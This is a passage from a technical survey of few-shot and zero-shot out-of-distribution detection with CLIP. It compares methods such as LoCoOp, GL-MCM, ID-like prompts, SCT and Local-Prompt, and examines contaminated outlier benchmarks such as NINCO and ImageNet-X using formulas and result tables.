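The second part gives little protection to any one class. Averaging the cosines over 1,000 prototypes amounts to comparing t with a single average direction, so a text that matches only daisies raises the average very little. TINS therefore adds a filter, which keeps a learned text only if, for every class, the text is less similar to the class's prototype than the class's name is. The filter would probably drop a text learned from an ordinary daisy, but one learned from an odd-looking daisy could pass. Odd-looking ID images are also the ones a detector is most likely to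 mistake for outliers.

On the usual ImageNet-1k test, Yang and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 6.72% for TINS, compared with 14.04% for InterNeg, an earlier method that also adapts during testing. NegPrompt's average is much higher, at 23.01%, but unlike TINS it doesn't learn from the stream of test images.

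## Pushing class prompts away from background regions (LoCoOp)

LoCoOp (Local regularized Context Optimization) takes its outliers from the labelled training photographs. It learns a prompt as CoOp does, but adds a loss term that treats background patches, such as sky, grass or floor, as examples that no class name should match.

The extra term addresses a side effect of CoOp, which compares each class text with one vector for the whole photograph, so anything that often appears beside the object can help lower the loss. If the golden retrievers in the training images lie on lawns, the text for "golden retriever" may move towards grass, and an empty lawn then looks like an ID image. Miyai and colleagues attribute CoOp's poor outlier detection to this effect.

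On the usual ImageNet-1k test with CLIP-B/16, LoCoOp reached an AUROC of 92.14% and an FPR95 of 33.52% with one training image per class. With 16 images per class, it reached 93.52% and 28.66%. These results also rely on a different test score, GL-MCM, which accounts for most of the drop in FPR95.

### One training step

CLIP-B/16 divides an image into a grid of 14 × 14 patches. Applying CLIP's own final projections to each patch separately gives 196 local features in the space shared with text, without any training. If f_i is the local feature of patch i and g_c is the text vector of class c, the patch has its own class probabilities:

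$$p_i(c)=\frac{e^{\cos(f_i,g_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'=1}^{C}e^{\cos(f_i,g_{c'})/\tau}}$$

C is the number of ID classes. LoCoOp calls a patch irrelevant if the photograph's true class y is not among the patch's K most probable classes, with K = 200. (K is a cut-off here, not the number of classes as in earlier formulas.) The set of irrelevant patches is

$$J=\{\,i:\operatorname{rank}\,p_i(y)>K\,\}$$

and the loss is

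$$L=-\log p_y(x)-\lambda H(p_j)\ \text{ for } j\in J,\qquad H(p_j)=-\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_j(c)\log p_j(c)$$

The first part of the loss is CoOp's cross-entropy for the whole image. The second, weighted by λ = 0.25, rewards high entropy H on the irrelevant patches, meaning that their predicted probabilities are spread evenly over the classes. Training ranks the classes again at every step because the text vectors keep changing.

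Suppose a training photograph shows a golden retriever on a lawn. The cross-entropy loss pulls the "golden retriever" text vector towards the vector of the whole image, which includes the grass. On a patch that shows the dog's ear, "golden retriever" might rank fourth, behind three other breeds, so the patch stays out of J and the new term doesn't apply to it. A patch of grass does enter J, because the class might rank 600th there.

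Suppose the grass patch has a similarity of 0.25 with "lawn mower" and about 0.18 with each of the other 999 class names. At τ = 0.01, "lawn mower" gets 52% of the probability and the entropy is 3.98, compared with 6.91 for an even spread. If training lowers the similarity with "lawn mower" to 0.20, its probability falls to 0.7%, the entropy rises to 6.90 and the loss falls by 0.73.

The new term has moved "lawn mower" away from the grass, but not "golden retriever", which had only 0.05% of the probability on that patch and rises to 0.1% as the distribution evens out. To separate "golden retriever" from grass, training needs a photograph of something else, such as a cannon, with a lawn in the background that matches "golden retriever" too well. If "golden retriever" ranked in the top 200 for the lawn in its own photograph, that patch would not enter J. LoCoOp therefore mainly uses the backgrounds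 of one class to correct the texts of others. All classes share the same 16 trainable vectors, so a correction can carry over from one class to another, but there is little capacity to correct each class separately.

### Outlier exposure with patches

LoCoOp's second term is an outlier-exposure loss whose outliers come from ID images. It uses the negative entropy of the output instead of the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, but both are smallest when every class gets the same probability.

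The two losses differ on very confident outputs. If one of 1,000 classes gets 99.99% of the probability, the original loss lowers that class's logit (its similarity divided by τ) with a gradient of about 1. The negative entropy's gradient is only about 0.002, so LoCoOp barely corrects a patch that matches one class with near certainty. CLIP's narrow range of similarities should make such patches rare.

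The patches take almost no effort to collect, and they are real image content, unlike the noise that failed as an outlier source in the original experiments. But they come from the same photographs as the ID objects, and each local feature contains some information about neighbouring patches because the encoder's earlier layers mix information between patches.

### The local score (GL-MCM)

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, also use local features, but only at test time and without training. They start from the fact that many ImageNet photographs contain more than the labelled object. Most pictures labelled "stretcher" also show people, for example, and the people can dominate the vector of the whole image. MCM may then reject the picture although a stretcher is in it. GL-MCM adds the best match between any patch and any class name:

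$$S_{\text{GL}}(x)=S_{\text{MCM}}(x)+w\,\max_{i,c}\,p_i(c)$$

Both parts use τ = 1. The LoCoOp experiments set the weight w to 1.

The local part is a poor detector by itself, with an average FPR95 of 73.59% on ImageNet-1k, because a patch shows too little of a large object. It helps most when ID objects share the picture with outliers. On such photographs from MS-COCO, FPR95 was 73.96% for MCM and 62.21% for GL-MCM. Users can also adjust the weight to decide whether a picture with a small ID object in one corner should count as ID. Miyai and colleagues recommend a weight of 1 for crowded pictures and 0.5 for ImageNet.

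On Textures, the local part lowered the AUROC of untrained CLIP from 86.10% to 83.63%. The local part takes the maximum over 196 patches and 1,000 class names, so a pattern has 196,000 chances to resemble one of the classes. Even so, GL-MCM has become a common score for few-shot methods, including the one in *Prompt Optimization Meets Subspace Representation Learning for Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

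### What the training adds to the score

Miyai and colleagues tested CoOp and LoCoOp with both scores, which lets readers separate the two gains. The table shows averages over the four usual outlier sets.

| Training | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, GL-MCM | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.82% | 35.47% | 90.76% | 90.83% |
| CoOp, 1 image per class | 44.81% | 36.58% | 90.03% | 90.25% |
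| LoCoOp, 1 image per class | 40.17% | 33.52% | 91.53% | 92.14% |
| CoOp, 16 images per class | 36.83% | 30.67% | 91.93% | 91.82% |
| LoCoOp, 16 images per class | 33.98% | 28.66% | 92.69% | 93.52% |

With 16 images, switching from CoOp with MCM to LoCoOp with GL-MCM lowers FPR95 by 8.17 points. Changing only the score from MCM to GL-MCM lowers it by 6.16 points, about three quarters of the total, and LoCoOp's training lowers it by another 2.01. The proportions are similar with one image.

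The local score raises LoCoOp's AUROC by 0.61 and 0.83 points but hardly changes AUROC for untrained CLIP or CoOp. This supports Miyai and colleagues' explanation that training on patches makes the local match more reliable. They also write that GL-MCM helps LoCoOp much more than CoOp in all settings. This holds for AUROC at all five training sizes they tried, but with one and 16 images, GL-MCM lowered CoOp's FPR95 more than LoCoOp's.

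The averages also hide large differences between the outlier sets. All the FPR95 values below use GL-MCM.

| Outlier set | No training | CoOp, 16 images | LoCoOp, 1 image | LoCoOp, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 15.18% | 14.60% | 24.61% | 16.05% |
| SUN | 30.42% | 28.48% | 25.62% | 23.44% |
| Places | 38.85% | 36.49% | 34.00% | 32.87% |
| Textures | 57.93% | 43.13% | 49.86% | 42.28% |

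On iNaturalist, untrained CLIP beats LoCoOp at both training sizes, partly because LoCoOp learns its prompt from so few photographs. One-shot CoOp also did worse than untrained CLIP, with an FPR95 of 21.30%. The 16-shot difference is small, and it reverses when the score's local weight is 0.5, with an FPR95 of 16.79% for LoCoOp and 17.42% for untrained CLIP.

Compared with CoOp at 16 images, LoCoOp gains 5.0 points on SUN, 3.6 on Places and less than one on Textures, but loses 1.5 on iNaturalist. LoCoOp trains on scenery, so it improves mainly at rejecting the scene images that make up SUN and Places.

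Other groups have reproduced the averages fairly closely. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Calibrated Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured an average FPR95 of 34.94% with one image and 29.47% with 16. *FA* (2025), which introduces another prompt-learning method, reports 32.53% and 28.94%. On iNaturalist, one-shot LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 28.81% and 21.97% in these reruns, so its weakness there is not limited to one experiment.

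### The cut-off, the cost and the accuracy

Miyai and colleagues varied K with 16 images per class. At K = 0, every patch counts as an outlier, including those on the object, and detection suffered. Detection improved sharply by K = 100 and stayed good from 200 onwards. At K = 1,000, no patch counts as an outlier and LoCoOp is the same as CoOp. Even at K = 980, where only about one patch per image counts as an outlier, LoCoOp was clearly better than CoOp. A precise outline of the object therefore seems unnecessary, provided the few chosen patches are good.

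They also tried choosing patches with probability thresholds. Taking patches where the true class had a probability below 1/1,000 gave an FPR95 of 28.65%, about the same as ranking. Taking patches whose entropy was below half its maximum gave 36.38%, worse than CoOp. They blame the difficulty of finding a threshold, but low entropy means a patch matches a few classes confidently, so this rule probably selects the object itself.

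K has to change with the number of classes. A cut-off of 200 would select nothing on ImageNet-100, where the lowest possible rank is 100. LoCoOp improved on CoOp there, lowering FPR95 from 13.82% to 10.77%, so that experiment must have used a smaller K. Miyai and colleagues suggest choosing K based on what the user knows about the classes, such as how many are easy to confuse.

LoCoOp takes about 1.4 times as long to train as CoOp and needs 1.1 times the memory. Training CoOp for 70 epochs instead of 50 did not improve it, so the extra training time doesn't explain LoCoOp's advantage. At test time, GL-MCM takes 5.97 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.59 for MCM.

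With 16 training images per class, LoCoOp classified 71.7% of ImageNet images correctly and CoOp 72.1%. Yu and colleagues found a similar gap, with LoCoOp at 71.43% and CoOp at 71.93%. Miyai and colleagues suggest that the grass behind a dog helps to identify it as a dog, so a prompt that ignores grass loses a useful clue. They did not test this directly, for example by painting over the backgrounds. With one image per class, LoCoOp is more accurate than CoOp, at 66.88% to 66.23%. Miyai and colleagues attribute this to the many patches that LoCoOp can learn from when labelled images are scarce. Both one-image results are slightly below the 67.01% that CLIP reaches without further training.

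### When a patch is a poor outlier

LoCoOp has no labels for its outliers, so it uses the model being trained to select irrelevant patches, and the model's mistakes become training data. If CLIP fails to recognise a dog's leg, the leg enters J and training lowers its similarity to the dog class names that fit it best. NegAS, the object-detection method that also trains on backgrounds, uses annotated boxes to prevent this.

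The two groups disagree about how often the selected patches fall on the object. Miyai and colleagues show photographs in which the patches avoid it, while Yu and colleagues show others in which large parts of the selection lie on it. Both rely on examples, but counting the selected patches that fall inside ImageNet's bounding boxes would settle the question.

Yu and colleagues also tested the effect indirectly. They ranked 64 images per class by how much probability a tuned model gave to the true class, then trained LoCoOp separately on the most and the least certain images. Detection was much worse after training on the uncertain images. Bad patches may be the reason, but uncertain images are also worse examples of their class. Training CoOp on the same two groups would show how much of the drop in detection is unrelated to patches.

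A patch can also be irrelevant to the photograph's label without being an outlier. If the dog has a tennis ball, the ball's patch is probably in J, although "tennis ball" is an ImageNet class. The same can happen to the sand in a beach photograph, since "seashore" is a class. In both cases the loss trains the model to be less confident in a correct match.

Miyai and colleagues justify separating objects from the background by citing an earlier theoretical result that a classifier using only foreground features can reach the optimal decision boundary, and they call the benefit theoretically guaranteed. But the guarantee holds only if the separation is correct, and they themselves explain the lost accuracy by assuming that the background carries information about the class.

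LoCoOp's most serious limitation is that it learns from background regions, which differ from unknown objects. Learning that grass is not a dog does little to help a model reject a wolf, which has fur, ears and a muzzle. When Yu and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty similar ones as outliers, LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 28.20%, and 34.40% with the roles reversed. Earlier tests of CLIP without further training, using MCM, gave 5.00% and 17.40%. These results come from separate experiments with different outlier scores, so training may not be the only cause of the gap, but they show no advantage for LoCoOp.

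### Crops as outliers (ID-like prompts)

Bai, Han and colleagues (2023), in *ID-like Prompt Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for outliers that resemble the ID classes more closely than grass does. They cut 256 random crops from each training image and compare them with the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The 32 best matches serve as ID images and the 32 worst as outliers. A poorly matching crop of a dog may still show some fur or part of a leg, and Bai and colleagues want such outliers because a wolf also has fur and legs.

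The method then learns one prompt per ID class and 100 outlier prompts that contain no class name. As in NegLabel, the test score S is the ID prompts' share of the total, but the learned outlier prompts replace the mined words. The loss combines cross-entropy on the ID crops, a term for the outlier crops and a penalty on outlier prompts that resemble one another.

For the outlier crops, Bai and colleagues tried two losses, −log(1 − S) and log S. Both fall as S falls, but they found the second better. The gradients suggest a reason. The first loss pushes down the ID prompts' part of the score with a strength of S, and the second with a strength of 1 − S. If a crop chosen as an outlier shows most of the dog and has a score of 0.95, the strength is 0.95 under the first loss and 0.05 under the second. The second loss may therefore reduce the effect of wrongly chosen crops.

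In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Bai and colleagues compared the crops with real outlier collections.

| Outliers used in training | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Crops, four images per class | 16.38% |
| Crops, one image per class | 24.94% |
| Textures | 28.07% |
| Places | 34.88% |
| SUN | 38.61% |
| iNaturalist | 41.12% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.15% |
| Bird photographs (CUB) | 61.83% |

The crops did best even though Textures, Places, SUN and iNaturalist also supplied the test outliers. But each dataset covers only one kind of content. Training on Places, for example, gave an FPR95 of 10.64% on Places but 75.57% on Textures. A varied mixture would be a stronger competitor and is closer to the training data recommended for outlier exposure.

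Bai and colleagues claim that their method, ID-like prompts, has an average FPR95 of 26.08% on ImageNet-1k with four images per class, 12.16 points better than LoCoOp. This average leaves out SUN, where their method had 42.03%, and the comparison uses LoCoOp's results with MCM scoring. With SUN included, ID-like prompts average 30.07%, slightly worse than the 29.61% that LoCoOp reached with GL-MCM.

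Bai and colleagues leave out SUN because 145 of 400 sampled images belonged to ID classes. The fault is real, but they kept Places, which they suspect has the same problem. If 36% of SUN's images behaved like ordinary ID images, even a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have an FPR95 of about 34%. LoCoOp's FPR95 on SUN is well below that, at 23.44%, so it must reject many of the images that Bai and colleagues count as ID. Most of these are probably scenes that contain an ID object, and whether a detector should accept them depends on the application.

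### Weighting patches by confidence (SCT)

Yu and colleagues keep LoCoOp's patches but trust them less when the model is unsure about the photograph. Their method, self-calibrated tuning (SCT), changes the loss to

$$L=-(1-p_y)\log p_y-\lambda\,p_y\,H(p_j)$$

where p_y is the probability of the true class for the whole image. If the model gives a dog photograph a p_y of 0.9, the classification term has a weight of 0.1 and the patch term 0.9λ. At a p_y of 0.2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2λ, so training concentrates on recognising the dog. The change adds no measurable training time, because LoCoOp already computes p_y.

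SCT lowered FPR95 from 34.94% to 31.09% with one image per class and from 29.47% to 26.47% with 16. AUROC rose by less than 0.3 points both times. On the splits with similar classes, FPR95 fell from 28.20% to 25.10% for ten ID classes and from 34.40% to 25.00% for twenty. Both rates were still far higher than the earlier results for untrained CLIP.

Testing each weight separately complicates the explanation. With one image per class, weighting only the classification term gave 31.14%, almost the full gain, even though this doesn't reduce the weight of bad patches. This weight reduces the influence of images that the model already classifies well, which may simply limit overfitting. With 16 images per class, each weight alone helped by about half a point or less, while using both helped by three points.

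### Separate prompts for patches, and later methods

LoCoOp compares the same class text with whole images and with patches. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Local-Prompt* that this blurs small differences, such as those between the foreheads of a cat and a tiger. They keep "a photo of a" plus the class name for the whole image and train separate prompts for the patches, along with a few negative prompts for outlier regions. As in ID-like prompts, the outliers are random crops that don't match the class name well. The loss uses only the k patches that match each text best, so it leaves out most of the background without needing labels for it. The test score adds an average over the best patch matches instead of the single best match that GL-MCM uses, so accidental matches should do less harm.

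The table compares average FPR95 on ImageNet-1k. The Local-Prompt results come from *Background Prompt for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). The first two values for ID-like prompts include SUN, and the third comes from Yu and colleagues' rerun.

| Method | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 33.52% | 29.61% | 28.66% |
| ID-like prompts | 31.78% | 30.07% | 32.12% |
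| SCT | 31.09% | 27.93% | 26.47% |
| Local-Prompt | 34.05% | 27.45% | 24.88% |

Local-Prompt has more to learn and needs more images, but with 16 images it performs best of the four methods. It also avoids LoCoOp's weakness on iNaturalist, achieving an FPR95 of 9.01% there.

Combining patches with mined labels works better still. When Yu and colleagues applied NegLabel's mined labels to a model trained with SCT on 16 images per class, FPR95 fell to 22.34%, compared with 25.40% for NegLabel alone. KR-NFT, which also combines mined labels with crops, reached a similar 22.79% with four images per class.

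All these patch methods depend on local features that align with text, and Miyai and colleagues acknowledge that LoCoOp would be hard to apply to a model without them. CLIP's local features may be inadequate for specialised subjects. *Local-Global Prompt Learning via Sparse Optimal Transport* (2026), which matches ten selected patches per image with local prompts to improve classification, suggests that they are inadequate for aircraft models, which may differ only in a detail of the wing or fuselage.

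## How the methods compare on harder and cleaner tests

On the usual ImageNet-1k test, average FPR95 has fallen from 43% with MCM to 7% with TINS. The table lists the main methods and what each one needs.

| Method | ID images per class | Other data | What it trains | Learns during testing | CLIP weights | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | none | none | nothing | no | OpenAI | 90.77% | 42.74% |
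| ZOC, improved version | none | captions from a newer captioning model | nothing | no | OpenAI | 81.79% | 85.19% |
| EOE | none | names from GPT-3.5 | nothing | no | OpenAI | – | 30.09% |
| NegLabel | none | WordNet | nothing | no | OpenAI | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| Debiased mining | none | WordNet | nothing | no | OpenAI | 94.52% | 22.37% |
| CSP | none | WordNet and 14 general nouns | nothing | no | OpenAI | 95.76% | 17.51% |
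| CLIPN | none | 3 million captioned images | a "no" text encoder | no | LAION-2B | 93.10% | 31.10% |
| LSN | 64 | none | prompts | no | – | 92.96% | 30.22% |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 16 | none | prompts | no | OpenAI | 93.52% | 28.66% |
| Local-Prompt | 16 | none | prompts | no | – | – | 24.88% |
| NegPrompt | 16 | none | prompts | no | LAION-2B | 94.81% | 23.01% |
| KR-NFT | 4 | WordNet | changes to text vectors | no | – | – | 22.79% |
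| TINS | a few | WordNet | invented words | yes | – | – | 6.72% |

TINS uses more information than the other methods. It learns from the test images, and it starts from labels that Yang and colleagues choose by their distance from images of the ID classes. Among the methods that score each image separately, CSP has the lowest FPR95, and it needs neither training nor ID images.

Differences of about one point in FPR95 mean little, because results for the same method can vary by that much. MCM's average FPR95 is 42.74%, 42.77%, 42.82% or 43.93%, depending on who ran it, and Peng and colleagues compare their debiased mining with the highest of these. CLIPN and NegPrompt are harder to compare with the other methods because they use CLIP weights trained on LAION-2B, and the weights alone may change FPR95 by several points. CLIPN's results also vary between papers. Wang and colleagues reported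 an FPR95 of 23.94% on iNaturalist, while *NegRefine* reports 19.11%, the average of the three released CLIPN models.

### Outliers that contain ID objects

The test images are a bigger problem. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve outlier sets for ImageNet-1k. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background, and ignored unclear cases.

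The table gives their counts for six of the sets. Its last two columns come from Rozumnyi and colleagues, who tested EVA02-L, a large classifier trained on ImageNet, on each full set and on the sample left after cleaning. They used the best of 21 scores each time.

| Outlier set | Images with ID objects | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
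| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |

Some of the overlap comes from the categories themselves. Places has a "hayfield" category, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Its "underwater" pictures mostly show coral reefs or scuba divers, which are also ImageNet classes. Other overlap is accidental, such as when a picture of a striped texture shows a zebra. Papers also differ on the amount of overlap. For SUN, which Bitterwolf and colleagues did not check, *NegRefine* gives 26.2%, while Bai and colleagues found 36%.

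Contaminated images can count against the better of two detectors. In one picture, a flying fox (an outlier) has oranges, an ID class, behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges and accepted the image, which counts as an error. ResNet-50, an older network, misclassified the picture as a squirrel monkey, but with too little confidence to accept it, which counts as a correct rejection. Cleaning can also widen the gap between two detection scores. On Places, it lowered FPR95 by 19.6 points for the maximum softmax probability and by 26.3 points for Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the ID classes.

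These counts suggest a lower limit for FPR95 on the usual test. A perfect detector that accepts 95% of the images containing an ID object and rejects all the others would have an FPR95 of about 57% on Places, 25% on SUN, 24% on Textures and 2% on iNaturalist, or 27% on average. NegLabel and six other methods in the first table have averages below that. Even if TINS made all its errors on Places, it would accept at most 27% of the images there, so it must reject more than half of those that contain an ID object.

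Many of these rejections may be reasonable, since the object can be small or half hidden. But once FPR95 is below about 27%, lowering it further is weak evidence that a detector has become better at distinguishing known objects from unknown ones, because it may only be distinguishing scene pictures from ImageNet photographs.

### Results on clean outliers

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, to avoid this problem. They first used dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia to decide whether each class was outside ImageNet. The northern elephant seal qualified, for example, because unlike a sea lion it has no external ears. They then inspected every image themselves, with five likely ID classes shown as a reminder, and dropped any image with a partly visible or doubtful ID object.

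The CLIP methods do much worse on NINCO than on the usual test, and their results are much closer together. In *NegRefine*'s reruns with CLIP-B/16, FPR95 was 79.33% for MCM, 74.40% for GL-MCM, just under 69% for NegLabel and CSP, 66.51% for CLIPN and 61.96% for NegRefine. CLIPN trails NegLabel and CSP on the usual test but does slightly better than them here, though its three released models vary by about as much as its lead.

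Results on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests, show the same gap between easy and hard outliers. *COOkeD* (2025) lists OpenOOD's near outliers for ImageNet-1k as NINCO and SSB-hard, and its far outliers as iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The method of Xu and colleagues has an FPR95 of 18.17% on Textures, but 60.90% on NINCO and 69.96% on SSB-hard. The SSB-hard figure is partly an artefact, because even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% on that dataset.

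The image encoder matters more than the choice among recent methods. Replacing CLIP-B/16 with the largest CLIP model lowered NegRefine's FPR95 on NINCO from 61.96% to 44.68%. In *ClusterMine* (2025), MaxLogit, which uses only the highest similarity to an ID name, reached 58.03% with an even larger CLIP-style model, better than any CLIP-B/16 result above.

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP could not compete with classifiers trained on ImageNet on NINCO. But it did well on their "unit tests", sets of simple artificial images such as plain black or white ones. Several conventional detectors failed these tests, which is worrying because a broken camera can produce such images.

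### A benchmark built from similar classes

NINCO's photographs come from different sources than ImageNet's, so a detector could still rely on differences in style. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues built three benchmarks in which the ID images and outliers come from the same dataset.

ImageNet-X splits ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ID classes and outliers. WordNet groups these classes under 558 more general parents. Noda and colleagues put half of the classes under each parent on the ID side and half on the outlier side, then balanced the two sides at 500 classes and 25,000 images each. For example, the dalmatian is an ID class and the Great Pyrenees is an outlier. At least 116 parents must have only one class, so not every class has a close relative on the other side.

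ImageNet-FS-X adds images from ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and ImageNet-C (artificially corrupted images), divided in the same way. The outliers change style along with the ID images, so a detector can't identify them by style alone.

Wilds-FS-X uses two image collections from practical applications. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras and has 182 labels. The ID classes are 91 randomly chosen animals, and the outliers are the other 90 animals plus "empty", the label for pictures with no animal. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use, with 31 as ID classes and 31 as outliers. The test images include new camera locations for iWildCam and different years for FMoW.

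Noda and colleagues ran five zero-shot and four few-shot methods. CoOp used the MCM score and LoCoOp used GL-MCM. They trained CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt on 16 images per class, but trained ID-like prompts on only one because of the computing resources required. The few-shot results are averages over three runs.

The table gives AUROC, the only measure reported, with each method's rank in brackets. "Common" combines iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O into one outlier set, and "hard" combines SSB-hard and NINCO into another.

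| Method | Common | Hard | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52% (8) | 63.72% (8) | 74.32% (6) | 68.83% (6) | 76.42% (2) | 52.80% (8) |
| GL-MCM | 92.08% (7) | 67.43% (7) | 75.36% (5) | 70.79% (3) | 72.46% (3) | 52.85% (7) |
| NegLabel | 94.83% (1) | 70.44% (3) | 72.15% (8) | 68.50% (7) | 78.74% (1) | 53.73% (6) |
| EOE | 93.11% (4) | 67.85% (4) | 77.07% (3) | 71.76% (2) | 62.71% (6) | 55.45% (5) |
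| CLIPN, agreeing-to-differ | 93.76% (2) | 82.51% (1) | 77.08% (2) | 69.81% (4) | 61.60% (7) | 55.89% (4) |
| CoOp | 92.38% (6) | 67.54% (6) | 76.63% (4) | 69.41% (5) | 71.35% (4) | 56.44% (1) |
| LoCoOp | 93.49% (3) | 67.77% (5) | 73.74% (7) | 68.40% (8) | 65.50% (5) | 55.99% (3) |
| NegPrompt | 92.73% (5) | 76.91% (2) | 80.95% (1) | 75.14% (1) | 57.62% (9) | 56.33% (2) |
| ID-like prompts | 90.35% (9) | 60.43% (9) | 67.42% (9) | 62.28% (9) | 60.18% (8) | 51.37% (9) |

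A method's rank on common outliers barely predicts its rank on ImageNet-X. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.22, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. NegLabel falls from first to eighth, below plain MCM, probably because its mining tends to leave out the names of close relatives of the ID classes. NegPrompt rises from fifth to first. LoCoOp falls from third to seventh, behind GL-MCM, which uses the same score without training, so LoCoOp's training on background patches didn't help when the outliers resembled the ID classes.

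The correlation between the methods' results on ImageNet-X and iWildCam is −0.43, so their order partly reverses. On iWildCam, NegPrompt drops to last place, while NegLabel and MCM take the top two places. On FMoW, every method is within seven points of chance, so the ranks mean little.

As a group, the few-shot methods do no better than the zero-shot methods on similar classes. Their average AUROC on ImageNet-X is 74.7%, compared with 75.2% for the zero-shot methods. Without ID-like prompts, which had only one image per class, the few-shot average is 77.1%, and most of its lead over the zero-shot average comes from NegPrompt.

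I would put less weight on the column for hard outliers. CLIPN and NegPrompt are far ahead there, and only their original versions used LAION-2B weights. Noda and colleagues don't say which weights they used. Contamination is also severe. If they used both sets in full, SSB-hard supplied 89% of the outliers, and about 37% of all the outliers contained ID objects. A perfect detector could do no better than chance on those images, which would limit its AUROC to about 81%, slightly below CLIPN's 82.51%.

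ImageNet-X may have a milder form of the same fault, because ImageNet photographs often show several objects and Noda and colleagues don't describe checking the outlier images for ID objects.

### Do the methods fail on the same images?

These averages don't show whether negative labels, "no" prompts and learned prompts fail on the same images. The opposite ranks of NegLabel and NegPrompt suggest different weaknesses, but the two methods could still share many errors within each dataset.

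NegLabel and CLIPN make some of the same errors on NINCO. At thresholds that accept 95% of ID images, NegLabel accepts 68.70% of the outliers and CLIPN accepts 66.51%, so at least 35% of the outliers are accepted by both. If the two methods' errors were independent, that share would be about 46%. The true share is probably higher than that, because some outliers look very much like an ID class to any image encoder.

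Bitterwolf and colleagues found that conventional networks tend to fail on the same classes. A vision transformer failed to flag as outliers 98% of the Galápagos fur seals in NINCO, which resemble sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which it confused with bagels. ConvNeXt, a network with a different design, rarely did better on the classes where the transformer failed. Comparing the CLIP methods' scores image by image would show whether combining them could help.

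### Different words for near and far outliers

Rozumnyi and colleagues use even harder outliers. An earlier project had relabelled ImageNet's validation images and left 2,597 of them without a class. Annotators examined each one using image search and a multimodal language model, and kept the 655 they could confidently name as something outside ImageNet's classes. More than half of those 655 show a close relative of the class on the original label, such as another breed of dog.

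The next test compared two lists of negative labels, both used with NegLabel's basic score. One list had 5,000 words mined from WordNet. The other had about 19,600 labels, which GPT-5.4 produced by naming 20 close relatives of each ID class. The table shows FPR95 averaged over eight vision-language models.

| Outliers | WordNet words | Close relatives | Both lists | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
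| iNaturalist | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | – |
| Places | 47.7% | 73.4% | 63.1% | – |
| SSB-hard | 62.3% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 22.9% |
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| The 655 relabelled images | 74.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% | 13.8% |

Close relatives help most with the relabelled images and do badly on plants and scenes. Using both lists is a reasonable compromise, but on Places it is 15 points worse than WordNet alone. With CLIP-B/16, even the true names left an FPR95 of 33.6% on the relabelled images, so better words alone would not be enough for that model.

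EOE's results depend heavily on the prompt. On the relabelled images, its prompt for fine-grained outliers gave an average FPR95 of 70.2% and its prompt for near outliers gave 83.4%, compared with 79.7% for MCM. The language model also generates different names each time, and over 30 lists from the fine-grained prompt, the standard deviation of FPR95 was 7.8 points.

### New styles and correct labels

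All nine methods lost AUROC when Noda and colleagues added the new image styles. They conclude that few-shot methods lose more because training ties them to one style, but the evidence for this is weak. Few-shot methods lost an average of 5.9 points and zero-shot methods 5.3, and CLIPN lost the most, at 7.3. NegLabel lost the least, at 3.7.

*NegRefine* reports a smaller effect with its cleaner outlier sets. When sketches replaced the ID photographs, NegLabel's average FPR95 rose from 35.11% to 36.59%. But the outliers in that test were still ordinary photographs, whereas those in ImageNet-FS-X also change style.

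A system also has to label the images it accepts, and few-shot training has a clear advantage at this. Without it, CLIP named the right animal in 7.63% of iWildCam's ID images from familiar camera locations and 14.68% from new ones. Few-shot training with LoCoOp raised these figures to 45.43% and 43.10%. NegLabel is the best detector on iWildCam, but it leaves CLIP's labels unchanged, so a user would get the wrong species for most of the animals it accepts.

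MCM reaches an AUROC of 76.42% even though its classifier is almost always wrong. The pictures labelled "empty" may be the reason, since detecting whether an animal is present is much easier than identifying its species, but Noda and colleagues don't give separate results for those pictures. A more useful measure for such a system would be the share of ID images that it both accepts and labels correctly.

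### Choosing a threshold

AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR95 sets one using the scores of the test set's own ID images. Rozumnyi and colleagues, for example, had 48,365 such images. Someone deploying a detector has to choose a threshold beforehand, and a zero-shot user has no ID images to set it with.

Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. In *ClusterMine*'s results on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MaxLogit, 85.22% to 83.98%, but a worse FPR95, 64.99% to 58.03%. MaxLogit is the better choice for a user who wants to keep 95% of ID images.

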